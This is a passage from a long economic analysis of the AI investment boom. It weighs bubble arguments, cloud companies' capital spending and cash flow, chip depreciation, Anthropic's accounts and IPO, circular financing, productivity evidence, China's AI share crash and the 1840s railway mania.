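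Defenders of bubbles can reply that shareholders chose to take the risk, and that on average they may not do badly. Wang and Chen cite research showing that a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower average returns. But results differ greatly between investors who sold in time and those who bought near the top. After March 2000 the Nasdaq index lost almost 80% of its value and took 15 years to regain its peak, according to The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble*.

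The reply does not apply to people who never bought shares. Janeway himself says that crashes ruin employees as well as their employers. The internet crash led to a milder downturn than earlier technology manias largely because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and the government supported the economy. The harm to people who never invested is a strong reason to prefer bubbles in shares to bubbles in debt. It is a weaker objection to the claim that bubbles get useful things built, which could be true even if the losses fall unfairly.

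### Whether the money would have come anyway

We cannot know which of the networks built in the 1990s would exist without the bubble. Governments can also pay for useful technology. The American government built the interstate highways. Its Department of Defense funded early research on computing and, as the first customer for the new chips, helped their makers bring down costs. In Janeway's history, private speculators could take over by about 1980 because the state had already paid for much of the riskiest work. He concludes that governments cannot create a productive bubble on command, but can prepare good targets for speculation.

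The large technology companies could have paid for many AI data centres out of their profits, without a rising share price, though they might have built fewer or built them later. The safest claim for defenders of bubbles is therefore that bubbles get useful technology built sooner. If a bubble pays for a network that careful investors would have built ten years later, it contributes ten years of use, minus the cost of everything it built that nobody needed.

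The value of those extra years depends on how long the equipment lasts. A railway can still be in use decades later, when its best customers appear. Thompson notes that most of the large cloud companies write off AI chips over about five years, and that the chips may not stay useful even that long. If AI's best uses are as slow to arrive as Janeway's examples, today's chips will be useless by the time anyone finds those uses. Thompson is more hopeful about chip factories and electricity supply. Microsoft's finance chief has said that the company's data-centre space and power should last 15 to 20 years. A bankruptcy could then leave later users with cheap power, if the builders choose power plants with low running costs.

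The wait may also be short, since companies are already paying for AI. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026), Thompson decided that AI was not in a bubble after all. If he is right, his defence of bubbles four months earlier is unnecessary, because investors expecting ordinary profits would have had enough reason to build.

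## The view that demand drives the spending

Executives of the large cloud companies say they build data centres because customers want more computing than the companies can supply, and that demand keeps growing because the models keep improving. They disagree with both critics and defenders of bubbles, who assume that investors' enthusiasm decides much of what gets built.

### Sold out until 2028

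Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on a podcast released on 23 October 2026 that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and "a good chunk" for 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026). AWS holds some capacity back for customers without long contracts. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), reporting in Korean for inews24, adds that Jassy thought even much higher investment would not waste capital. On 29 October, Jassy told analysts, "Almost as fast as we install capacity, customers are gobbling it up" (Millward, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, 2026).

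Jassy sells the capacity he says is short. Talk of a shortage encourages customers to sign early and investors to accept about $220 billion of capital expenditure in one year. The podcast also belonged to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Other executives who make the same case have similar interests. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, called the company "capacity constrained" while defending its own spending of roughly $200 billion, according to Lake (2026) in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, told analysts that AI agents were a big reason for record server sales.

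Buyers have less reason to exaggerate. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) mentions software practitioners who had trouble getting even ordinary AWS servers at short notice and met similar limits at other providers. These few complaints don't show how large the shortage is, but they suggest that the one Jassy described is real.

Microsoft's results come closer to testing this view. In the quarter to September 2026, its engineers got more work out of its AI chips and found underused ordinary processors. Microsoft sold the extra capacity, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, gave this as one reason for faster growth, according to the company's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If a lack of customers had been holding sales back, the extra capacity would have stayed idle.

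The executives also have some evidence that better models increase demand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that advances in OpenAI's models had directly helped the Microsoft service that sells them. Agents now open more than a third of all proposed code changes on GitHub, Microsoft's site for software developers, and the number they open has grown sixfold in six months. An agent can work for hours on one request, so it uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. On Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from several makers, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) rose nearly 17-fold in a year.

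### Whose demand it is

A sold-out data centre shows that customers have signed contracts, but some of those customers are AI labs that pay partly with investors' money. To that extent, speculative investment still funds the data centre indirectly.

Nadella has raised a version of this objection himself. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told analysts that selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" could produce a few quarters of growth but was "not a business". He was promoting Microsoft's wider range of business customers, although Microsoft also takes very large orders and reported another that quarter. Jassy's best answer is that well over half of AWS's AI revenue comes from inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. Inference usually means that somebody is using the product, but that person may not be paying, since labs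 also need computing to serve people who use their chatbots for free.

Shortages can also start on the supply side. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip maker Broadcom, said his company could "ship significantly more" but worried about whether customers would put the chips to use on time. His forecast allowed for a lack of data-centre sites (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Customers who expect a shortage may reserve more than they need, which would make demand look larger than it is.

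Share prices are better evidence for the executives' view. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its spending forecast to as much as $205 billion, and its shares fell more than 6% the next day. A company that was building mainly to please investors would presumably have held back after that, but in October Porat said that spending would rise significantly again in 2027. Amazon's shares also fell, by more than 7%, after it reported the fastest AWS growth in nearly five years. That example is less clear, because Bishop (2026), in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*, notes that Amazon's earnings had missed analysts' estimates. Neither fall shows how investors would react if a company stopped building, which is the reaction critics think executives fear.

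### Why building too little may cost more

Executives can justify building for uncertain demand if they believe that having too little capacity would be worse than having too much. They also have to decide years before they know how many customers will come, because "by the time you need it, it's too late," as Porat said.

Suppose a data centre that stands idle when demand is low costs its owner 30, and a company without a data centre loses 120 in missed business when demand is high. If the chance of high demand is p, the average loss is 30 × (1 − p) for a company that builds and 120 × p for one that does not. The two are equal when p = 30 / (30 + 120) = 20%, so building is the better choice when p is above 20%.

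If there is a 25% chance that the data centre will be needed, building it costs 22.5 on average and not building it costs 30. The company should therefore build, even though there is a 75% chance that the data centre will stand idle. An empty data centre would not prove that its owner was foolish or influenced by investors' enthusiasm.

The result depends heavily on the assumed loss of 120 from a missed market, which nobody can measure. If the loss were only 60, the company would need a 33% chance of high demand, and if it were 30, the chance would have to be 50%. Jassy thinks the loss is large because customers who move their data and applications to AWS run AI models close to that data, and then need more storage, networking and computing. A company that cannot serve a customer at the start may lose all the later sales too.

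The cost of idle capacity depends on how fast demand grows. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. At that rate, a company that had built 40% too much capacity would be using all of it within a year. At 10% a year, that would take about three and a half years, and the chips would have lost much of their value by then. Chips and other short-lived equipment make up roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure.

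### If every company builds

The calculation can be right for each company and still lead the industry to build too much. Suppose five cloud companies each plan a data centre for the same customers. There is a 40% chance that demand will be high enough to fill two of the data centres. Otherwise, all five will stand idle.

If five companies each ignore their rivals, each sees a 40% chance of success, well above the 20% it needs, and builds a data centre. Only two of the five data centres can ever fill, so each company's real chance is 40% × 2/5 = 16%. Given that the other four are building, each would have been better off staying out.

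Companies that take their rivals into account would do better, but they would still build too much. If three build, each has a 40% × 2/3, or about 27%, chance of getting customers. The third company is right to build, although at least one of the three data centres is certain to stand idle. If that company stayed out, most of the 120 it lost would go to whichever rival served the customers. The industry as a whole would lose nothing, so the third data centre wastes 30 of the industry's money.

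British railway companies in the nineteenth century faced a similar choice. The asset manager Payden describes how they sometimes built branch lines that overlapped with a competitor's, because letting the competitor build first might have put them out of business. Jassy comes close to this reasoning when he says that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese report on the results call (2026).

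The companies mainly reply that there is no surplus. Amazon says it can already see its largest capacity deals into 2029, so it is building partly for customers who have signed. In October, Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted that the boom would most likely end in massive destruction of capital in the United States. Porat called it illogical to say that a company could be short of capacity because of strong demand yet unable to earn a return.

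A company can run out of capacity and still lose money if it sells below cost. Porat's reply therefore depends on prices as well as demand. Alphabet had some support on this point, since its cloud business was making a growing operating profit even as the company's overall cash flow turned negative. But a shortage today is weak evidence that the data centres opening in 2028 will be needed, because every competitor's new capacity will arrive then too.

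Payden thinks the comparison with railways is misleading, because two cities probably need only one efficient line between them, whereas more computing is always useful. It worries more about a shortage of computing than a glut. But extra capacity would mainly benefit customers, through lower prices, and its owners would still lose money.

Jassy's remarks suggest another answer, that Amazon would not be the one to suffer from a glut. He claimed that a cloud company's operating margin is about 35 percentage points worse when it rents capacity from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in AI computing, than when it leases data centres for the long term. In a glut, companies with low costs could cut prices and survive. The neoclouds are more exposed, partly because many borrow from private lenders, as Shontell (2026) points out in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies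 warning*. This is an argument for Amazon's spending, but the industry as a whole may still overbuild. Nadella says that Microsoft will turn down large customers if the price is wrong, which would limit overbuilding if its competitors did the same.

### Andrew Ng's three layers

The computer scientist Andrew Ng accepts part of the executives' case. His undated letter *Understanding the AI Bubble*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, divides AI investment into three layers and judges each separately.

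Ng thinks investors put too little money into applications, the products that people and businesses use. He also thinks infrastructure for inference, the second layer, needs much more investment, because providers already struggle to meet demand and several of his own teams worry about getting enough capacity. He is least confident about infrastructure for training new models, where he is "cautiously optimistic" but thinks there could be a bubble. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, and customers may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A lab that has spent billions on its own model might then be unable to charge enough to recover the cost.

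Ng argues that applications must, almost by definition, be worth more than the layers beneath them. If customers pay 100 for an application, its maker cannot keep paying 120 for the model and computing behind it. The argument holds only in the long run, because investors can cover the missing 20 for years. It also shows only that applications must become valuable for the infrastructure to pay for itself. If they don't, the infrastructure would lose money.

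Ng runs AI Fund, a venture studio that builds application companies, so he gains if investors come to agree with him. His doubts about training have held up fairly well since he wrote the letter. Wood's warning in October 2026 was based on the same threat, from cheap Chinese models. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, told Shontell that 70% of its usage came from outside China. Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, rose tenfold in a year, and the company aims to match leading models within three to six months at a fraction of the training cost. Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of tasks within two or three years. That would do little harm to cloud companies, since they rent out computing whichever model a customer chooses, but it would hurt a lab that depends on having the best one.

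Ng's explanation of why AI applications lack money does not fit the view that demand alone drives spending. Many venture capitalists told him that they did not know how to pick winning applications but had a better idea of how to spend a billion dollars on infrastructure. Some also believed that the labs' next models would wipe out most applications. These habits and fears, rather than customer demand, decided what got built. Ng also worries that if training companies collapsed, investors might irrationally abandon the rest of AI, including products that customers wanted. This could happen only if investors had considerable power over products.

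### Which products disappear

If customers decide what gets built, companies should drop products that customers do not pay for. A shortage of computing makes this more likely, because a product then has to earn more than other uses of the same chips, not just more than it costs to run. Suppose an hour of chip time costs $0.50 to run and earns $1 in a video app or $4 in a coding tool. With chips to spare, the company keeps both products. With too few chips for both, each hour given to the video app costs the company $3 in lost sales. OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator, may be an example.

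Nadella gives a similar account of how Microsoft allocates its computing capacity. He told analysts that the capacity is interchangeable, so the company can move it to the "highest-value opportunities" among its cloud services, Foundry, and its AI assistant, Copilot. He did not say how Microsoft measures value. An executive who expects investors to reward a fast-growing chatbot could also call the chatbot a "highest-value" opportunity and give it more chips than its sales justify.

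Several outcomes would count against the demand view. A company might close a product that covers its full costs because the market is too small to excite investors. It might also spend years running a product that few people pay for while turning away customers who would pay for the same chips. A closure after a failed funding round would be ambiguous, since investors may have declined to invest because the product had too few customers.

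Charging by use should make demand easier to see because it ties revenue more closely to what people do with a product. An employer that buys Copilot for every worker pays the same whether or not they use it, so the sale may reflect a manager's enthusiasm. Microsoft says the number of Copilot customers paying by use grew by more than 75% in a quarter, but it did not say how many there were. On 1 December 2026 it was due to turn on usage-based billing by default for its small-business Copilot licences, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user each month. The resellers who manage these licences can set the limit to zero. If most of them do, small businesses probably value the extra AI work less than Microsoft hopes.

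## Can AI revenue repay the investment?

A data centre has to earn enough to cover its running costs, replace equipment as it wears out and give investors a return. Cloud executives describe a shortage of computing, but that alone does not show that their data centres will earn that much. By December 2026, the largest cloud companies and Anthropic had published enough figures for a rough estimate, but OpenAI had not.

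### The cash going out

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, based on company forecasts added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of this money goes to AI, but Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

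Three of the four companies no longer generate enough cash to cover their capital expenditure. Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese business report, compares their free cash flow (cash generated minus capital expenditure) for the quarter to September.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
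| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Some of these figures reflect one-off events. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter, but it would still have been about $4 billion short without it. Microsoft spent about $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered data centres late, but its cash flow would have stayed positive even at the planned level. Over the past twelve months, the four companies together had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

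Amazon has borrowed heavily to cover the gap. It took on $115.1 billion of new long-term debt in nine months, and its total long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion, according to 董 in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*. Its quarterly interest bill more than tripled, to $1.7 billion. That is small beside the record operating income of $28.1 billion Amazon (2026) reported for the same quarter, so the company can easily afford its current debt.

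Alphabet has raised money from shareholders as well as lenders. In June it sold $84.8 billion of shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion of shares and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its long-term debt was nearly six times that of a year earlier, based on figures in 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026).

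Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that it is also creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Prior (2026) reports in *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and the software company Oracle had together sold about $194 billion of bonds in 2026 by early August.

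Industry-wide estimates of AI debt and other commitments depend on what the analyst counts. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the $599 billion estimate alongside a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion, which leaves out some private deals. The Bank of England puts the largest cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including off-balance-sheet commitments. Moltzen (2026) explains in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* that pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks hold much of the debt, so they would share the losses if demand fell short.

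Janeway, a venture capitalist who defends some bubbles, thinks they do less harm when speculators use their own money. The AI boom became more dangerous by that test during 2026. The rating agency S&P, cited by Yicai, expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until about 2029.

### What the spending has to earn

Suppose a company spends 100, with 60 going on chips that last five years and 40 on buildings that last twenty. Each year the chips lose 12 in value and the buildings lose 2, so the company needs 14 a year after running costs to break even. Investors who require an 8% return also want 8 in the first year, which brings the total to 22. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, the company needs revenue of about 37 a year (22 / 0.6).

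If the chips last only three years, they lose 20 in value each year and the buildings lose 2. The company then needs revenue of 50 to have 30 left after running costs. Shortening the chips' life by two years therefore raises the revenue it needs by more than a third. The first year is the hardest because investors have less money tied up in the equipment in later years, as it wears out.

The four companies plan to spend $730 billion in 2026, at the midpoint of their range. By this arithmetic, they need about $268 billion of extra revenue a year to justify that spending if chips last five years, and $365 billion if they last three.

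Cloud revenue is growing fast, though not yet by that much. In the third quarter, Amazon's AWS took in $46.0 billion (up 39% from a year earlier), Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion (up 48%) and Google Cloud $30.7 billion (up 103%). Together they took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion more at a yearly rate.

But data centres take time to open, so it is fairer to compare this growth with what the companies spent in 2025. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts that at about $410 billion. By the same arithmetic, the companies need $150 billion of extra revenue if chips last five years and $205 billion if they last three. They are therefore roughly on schedule if chips last five years, but about a quarter short if they last three.

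This comparison is crude. It understates the return on AI investment because the $410 billion includes spending by Meta, which earns its money from advertising, and some spending that only replaced old machines. But it also counts some growth that cloud companies would have had without AI, and revenue from customers who pay with investors' money.

Next year's target will be harder to meet. If all three clouds kept growing at their present rates, they would add about $262 billion of yearly revenue, just short of the $268 billion that the 2026 spending requires. But nearly half of that increase would have to come from Google Cloud doubling again. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, which would require a further $367 billion.

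Profits at the cloud companies look healthier than this. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36.2% in the third quarter and AWS's was 38.7%. But companies start depreciating a data centre only when it goes into service, so these profits don't yet include depreciation on the large share of equipment that is still on order or under construction. Margins in 2027 and 2028, when the equipment bought this year is running, will be a better guide.

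### How long a chip earns money

Nobody yet knows whether five years is the right lifespan to assume. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres with lives of seven to forty years. If the buildings last twenty years on average, Alphabet uses up about 12.6% of the original cost each year, less than in the example above.

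The company that owns the chips estimates those lifetimes, and a chip can keep working long after it has stopped earning much. Suppose a new chip rents for $4 an hour, costs $0.50 an hour to run, and loses 30% of its rental price each year as better chips arrive. The owner clears $3.50 an hour in the first year and only $0.46 in the fifth. The chip is still worth running, so the owner can truthfully say that it lasted five years. But over those years the owner has cleared less than half of what the chip would have brought in, after running costs, at a steady $4.

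A shortage slows the fall in value of old chips, since customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones, while a glut would speed it up. A company's estimate of how long its chips will last therefore depends partly on its forecast of demand, and a company that overestimates demand will probably also overestimate the life of its chips. If it later has to shorten its estimate, it must record the depreciation it missed as a loss.

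### Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026, Anthropic became the first of the large independent labs to publish detailed accounts when it filed its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to buyers of its shares. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) compares this with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter.

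The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Mowshowitz also mentions an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%, which would mean a profit of about $1.8 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, typically the shares companies give to staff. Those shares cost existing owners something, so the unadjusted loss is the safer guide.

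The net loss of $23.3 billion was far larger, but most of it involved no payment. Anthropic had raised money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 through a note that converts into ten shares, when each share is worth $10. If the share price doubles, the company owes its lender shares worth $200. Accounting rules then require it to record a $100 loss, even though it has paid nothing and its business has improved.

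Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to this effect and says the notes have in practice already become shares. The charges should therefore stop. The notes did cost existing shareholders something, because the lenders received a larger part of the company than 100 would now buy.

Anthropic's cash position is more informative than its net loss, for critics and defenders alike. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money in its history. In the first half of 2026, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, which few people who called the labs hopelessly unprofitable in 2025 would have predicted.

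Fortune puts Anthropic's future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $67 billion a year. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. Revenue growing twelvefold in a year could easily cover those payments, but Anthropic could not make them if its revenue stopped growing. Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more computing.

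### The IPO

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. They opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 and rose as high as $114.99, CBS News reported, but fell to around $97 within about half an hour. They closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), so investors who bought at the opening price were down 13% by the close.

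Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price on a day when the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% and American indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Such a gain in a falling market suggests strong demand for the shares. It also means that Anthropic could have raised about $14 billion more by selling them at the closing price.

News organisations valued Anthropic differently on its first day of public trading. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion at the close, while CBS News put it above $2 trillion at the day's high. The fall in the share price explains less than half of the difference. The rest probably comes from how many shares each counted, since a company may have promised staff and lenders many shares that it has not yet issued. On Bhuiyan's figure, the public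 bought about 7% of Anthropic, so a fairly small number of shares set the price for all the others.

By the formula used to value the earlier share at 60, a company worth $1.3 trillion must pay its owners about $52 billion next year if they require an 8% return and its payments grow by 4% a year. If the payments begin only after five years, the first must be about $76 billion, which is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its current rate. Investors evidently expect the company to become several times larger and to keep a good part of its revenue as profit, even though rival labs will be selling similar models.

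### What outsiders know about OpenAI

OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed its shares. Private companies do not have to publish accounts, so most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from its executives or from journalists who have spoken to its investors. In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would end the year with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion and that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors it now aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The company had earned $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and used about $8 billion in cash.

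The two spending figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that part of the $1.4 trillion was a plan OpenAI could alter rather than an obligation. Critics who add up the labs' announced commitments may therefore overstate what the labs owe, and cloud companies that count on the money may receive less than they expect.

These figures are also old for this industry. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and OpenAI's may have changed a lot since February. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would cover about fifteen years of losses at the 2025 rate, but only a few years if its computing bills grew as planned and its sales did not.

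### When a supplier funds its customer

Amazon's deal with Anthropic is a clear example of circular financing, in which a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. In April 2026 the companies announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, and that Amazon would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more later.

Amazon invests the $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic pays AWS more than $10 billion a year on average, so it could return the whole sum within about six months. Amazon reports that money as cloud sales, which makes AWS look busier. Amazon can also report a gain when other investors value Anthropic more highly. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. If Amazon paid tax on that income at the usual US rate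 of 21%, it made up about two-thirds of the company's $62.6 billion net income.

That gain does not come from selling anything, and it can reverse. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter, which one analyst quoted by Gerut attributed to its stake in SpaceX. If investors lost faith in Anthropic, Amazon's shares in the company would fall, and Anthropic might not be able to pay Amazon, its supplier.

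Circular financing is harmless when the customer could have paid without the supplier's help. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, that would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Anthropic must get the other $75 billion elsewhere. So far it has paid its bills almost entirely from sales, since most of the money it raised is still in the bank. For now, Amazon's investment has mainly secured a customer that could afford to buy anyway.

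A start-up with few sales of its own is different. Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in a small cloud company, which buys 10 of chips and rents them out for 1 a year. The chip maker reports sales of 10 although no outsider has paid for the chips, and other investors may mistake those sales for demand. Amazon's deal would start to resemble this if Anthropic's sales stopped growing while its payments to AWS kept rising.

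### Whether customers profit

AI revenue ultimately depends on people and businesses gaining more from AI than they pay for it. Critics of the boom often quote a 95% failure rate from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a report by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects.

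The famous figure includes companies that never ran a trial. About 60% of the organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had tried one and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. About one in four of those that ran a trial therefore succeeded. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations adopting them. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the researchers relied on what people told them about their companies. They also develop technology for connecting AI agents, so they had some interest in concluding that simpler tools had failed.

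Larger studies have found small effects. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had made no difference to their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

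*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro et al., 2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States. Firms that adopt AI may have been better run to begin with, so the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from how widely similar American firms used AI. They estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment. Larger firms gained most. The data predate agents that could work alone for hours, so the effect may be larger now.

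Whether AI makes workers 1% or 4% more productive matters a great deal to the cloud companies. Suppose a worker costs an employer $100,000 a year and AI makes that worker 1% more productive, a gain of $1,000. If the employer pays half of that to AI suppliers, the suppliers need about 540 million such workers to reach the $268 billion of extra revenue that one year's spending requires. That is more than the workforce of any country except China and perhaps India. With a 4% gain, they need about 134 million, a little less than the American workforce.

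Customers' spending is better evidence of what they think than surveys are, because managers rarely keep increasing spending on something useless. Yicai reports that Fortune 500 companies, the largest American businesses by revenue, spent nearly seven times as much on Amazon's Bedrock service as a year earlier. Some are probably still experimenting, though companies this large mostly spend their own money.

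Meta uses most of its AI itself, mainly to choose which advertisements people see. Its revenue rose 26% in a year, but its operating profit would have grown by only about 11% even without $9.9 billion in legal costs. AI is probably helping Meta to sell more advertising, but Meta's costs are rising faster than its sales. Meta has told investors that Muse, its own AI model, takes a great deal of computing to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year and says that Muse will then be profitable once it has enough revenue, so investors funding it today are relying on both the lower running costs and the revenue.

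### The fall in Chinese AI shares

Investors in China have already suffered a crash. The Star50, an index of leading AI and chip companies on the Chinese mainland, fell 40% in less than four months, erasing about $480 billion, according to AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Individual investors had asked to buy 8,000 times as many shares in the robot maker Unitree as were on offer, but the share price halved after trading began in August. Shares in two chip makers that had risen 400% and 700% on their first day of trading in 2025 also lost half their value.

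Traders could not point to one event that started the fall, but they mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Shares in two makers of optical parts fell by about 60%, partly because of that threat. For those companies, the crash may reflect politics more than new evidence about whether AI is profitable.

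But prices had also been extremely high relative to profits. At its peak, the index traded at nearly 250 times its companies' yearly profits, and after the crash it still traded at about 100 times, compared with about 30 for the Nasdaq 100. If the index's price and that ratio peaked at the same time, profits must have risen by about half while prices fell by 40%. Shares can therefore collapse even as profits grow, if buyers had already paid for much faster growth.

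The crash will probably affect what gets built. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management said that it would stop many companies from listing their shares. Chinese start-ups that had planned to go public will have to find money elsewhere, cut their costs or sell more of what they already make. If their products change as a result, those changes will be better evidence of how speculative money affects products than any share price.

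### Bubbles in some layers

China's experience fits Wang and Chen's May 2026 conclusion that parts of the AI industry can be in a bubble while others are not. They suggest measuring how far a price exceeds estimated value by subtracting the logarithm of the value from the logarithm of the price. In the earlier example, with a price of 100 and a fundamental value of 60, the result is about 0.51. But the estimate may be wrong, and if the share is really worth 100, the result is zero, so one high reading proves little. They would suspect a bubble if the gap kept growing while prices accelerated, enthusiasm ran high and sales remained weak.

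The paper's evidence is uneven. It reviews existing research and sets out a plan for tests, so its judgement about each layer rests on reported sales, prices and spending. Its positive assessment of the largest infrastructure suppliers, for example, relies heavily on the chip maker Nvidia, which had revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres.

Events since May have weakened the distinction they drew between these suppliers and the private labs, whose valuations worried them more. Anthropic's published accounts look stronger than outsiders could have known, although its valuation now assumes much more growth. Amazon and Alphabet have gone from generating cash to using it up. Nvidia's sales are largely other companies' capital expenditure, so its profits depend on its customers' willingness to keep spending more than they earn. Its accounts could look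 excellent until the quarter in which those customers stop ordering.

### What would prove either side wrong

Optimists expect revenue to catch up with spending. They would be wrong if the three large cloud companies kept building at the planned rate but added much less than $260 billion in yearly revenue between the third quarters of 2026 and 2027. An earlier sign would be a sharp drop in rental prices for three-year-old chips, which would show that the owners had overestimated how long their equipment would earn money. Another would be AI labs asking suppliers to let them pay less or later than their signed contracts require.

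Sceptics expect the money to run out before the profits arrive. They would be wrong if free cash flow at Amazon and Alphabet turned positive again by about 2029 while both were still building heavily. A recovery that came only from cutting capital expenditure would not count, since any company can save cash by giving up on growth. They would also be wrong if Anthropic paid its growing computing bills out of sales and left its IPO money largely untouched, or if researchers found that AI raised ordinary firms' profits by several per cent after its cost.

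## What earlier technology booms left behind

Nobody can yet know whether AI revenue will repay what investors are spending, but several earlier technology booms have ended. British investors paid for thousands of miles of railway in the 1840s. In the late 1990s, investors in America and Europe funded internet companies and the cables to connect their customers. AI lost much of its funding in the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s after a boom in programs called expert systems. All four episodes left something useful behind, though seldom what their backers had expected.

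### British railways in the 1840s

Early Victorian Britain badly needed better transport. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) writes in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that even where roads were good, the price of coal doubled within a dozen miles of the mine. Railways had already proved useful. Companies had built about 2,400 miles of line by 1845, many of them during a smaller boom in the 1830s. Those lines cost about twice the engineers' estimates but earned roughly what forecasters had promised, and investors who kept their shares did well. In the 1840s promoters offered the same on a much larger scale, and investors expected dividends of 10% a year.

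Private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied nearly all the money, and many had never bought shares before. Each company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and Parliament approved 2,700 miles of railway line in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the whole national budget was about £50 million.

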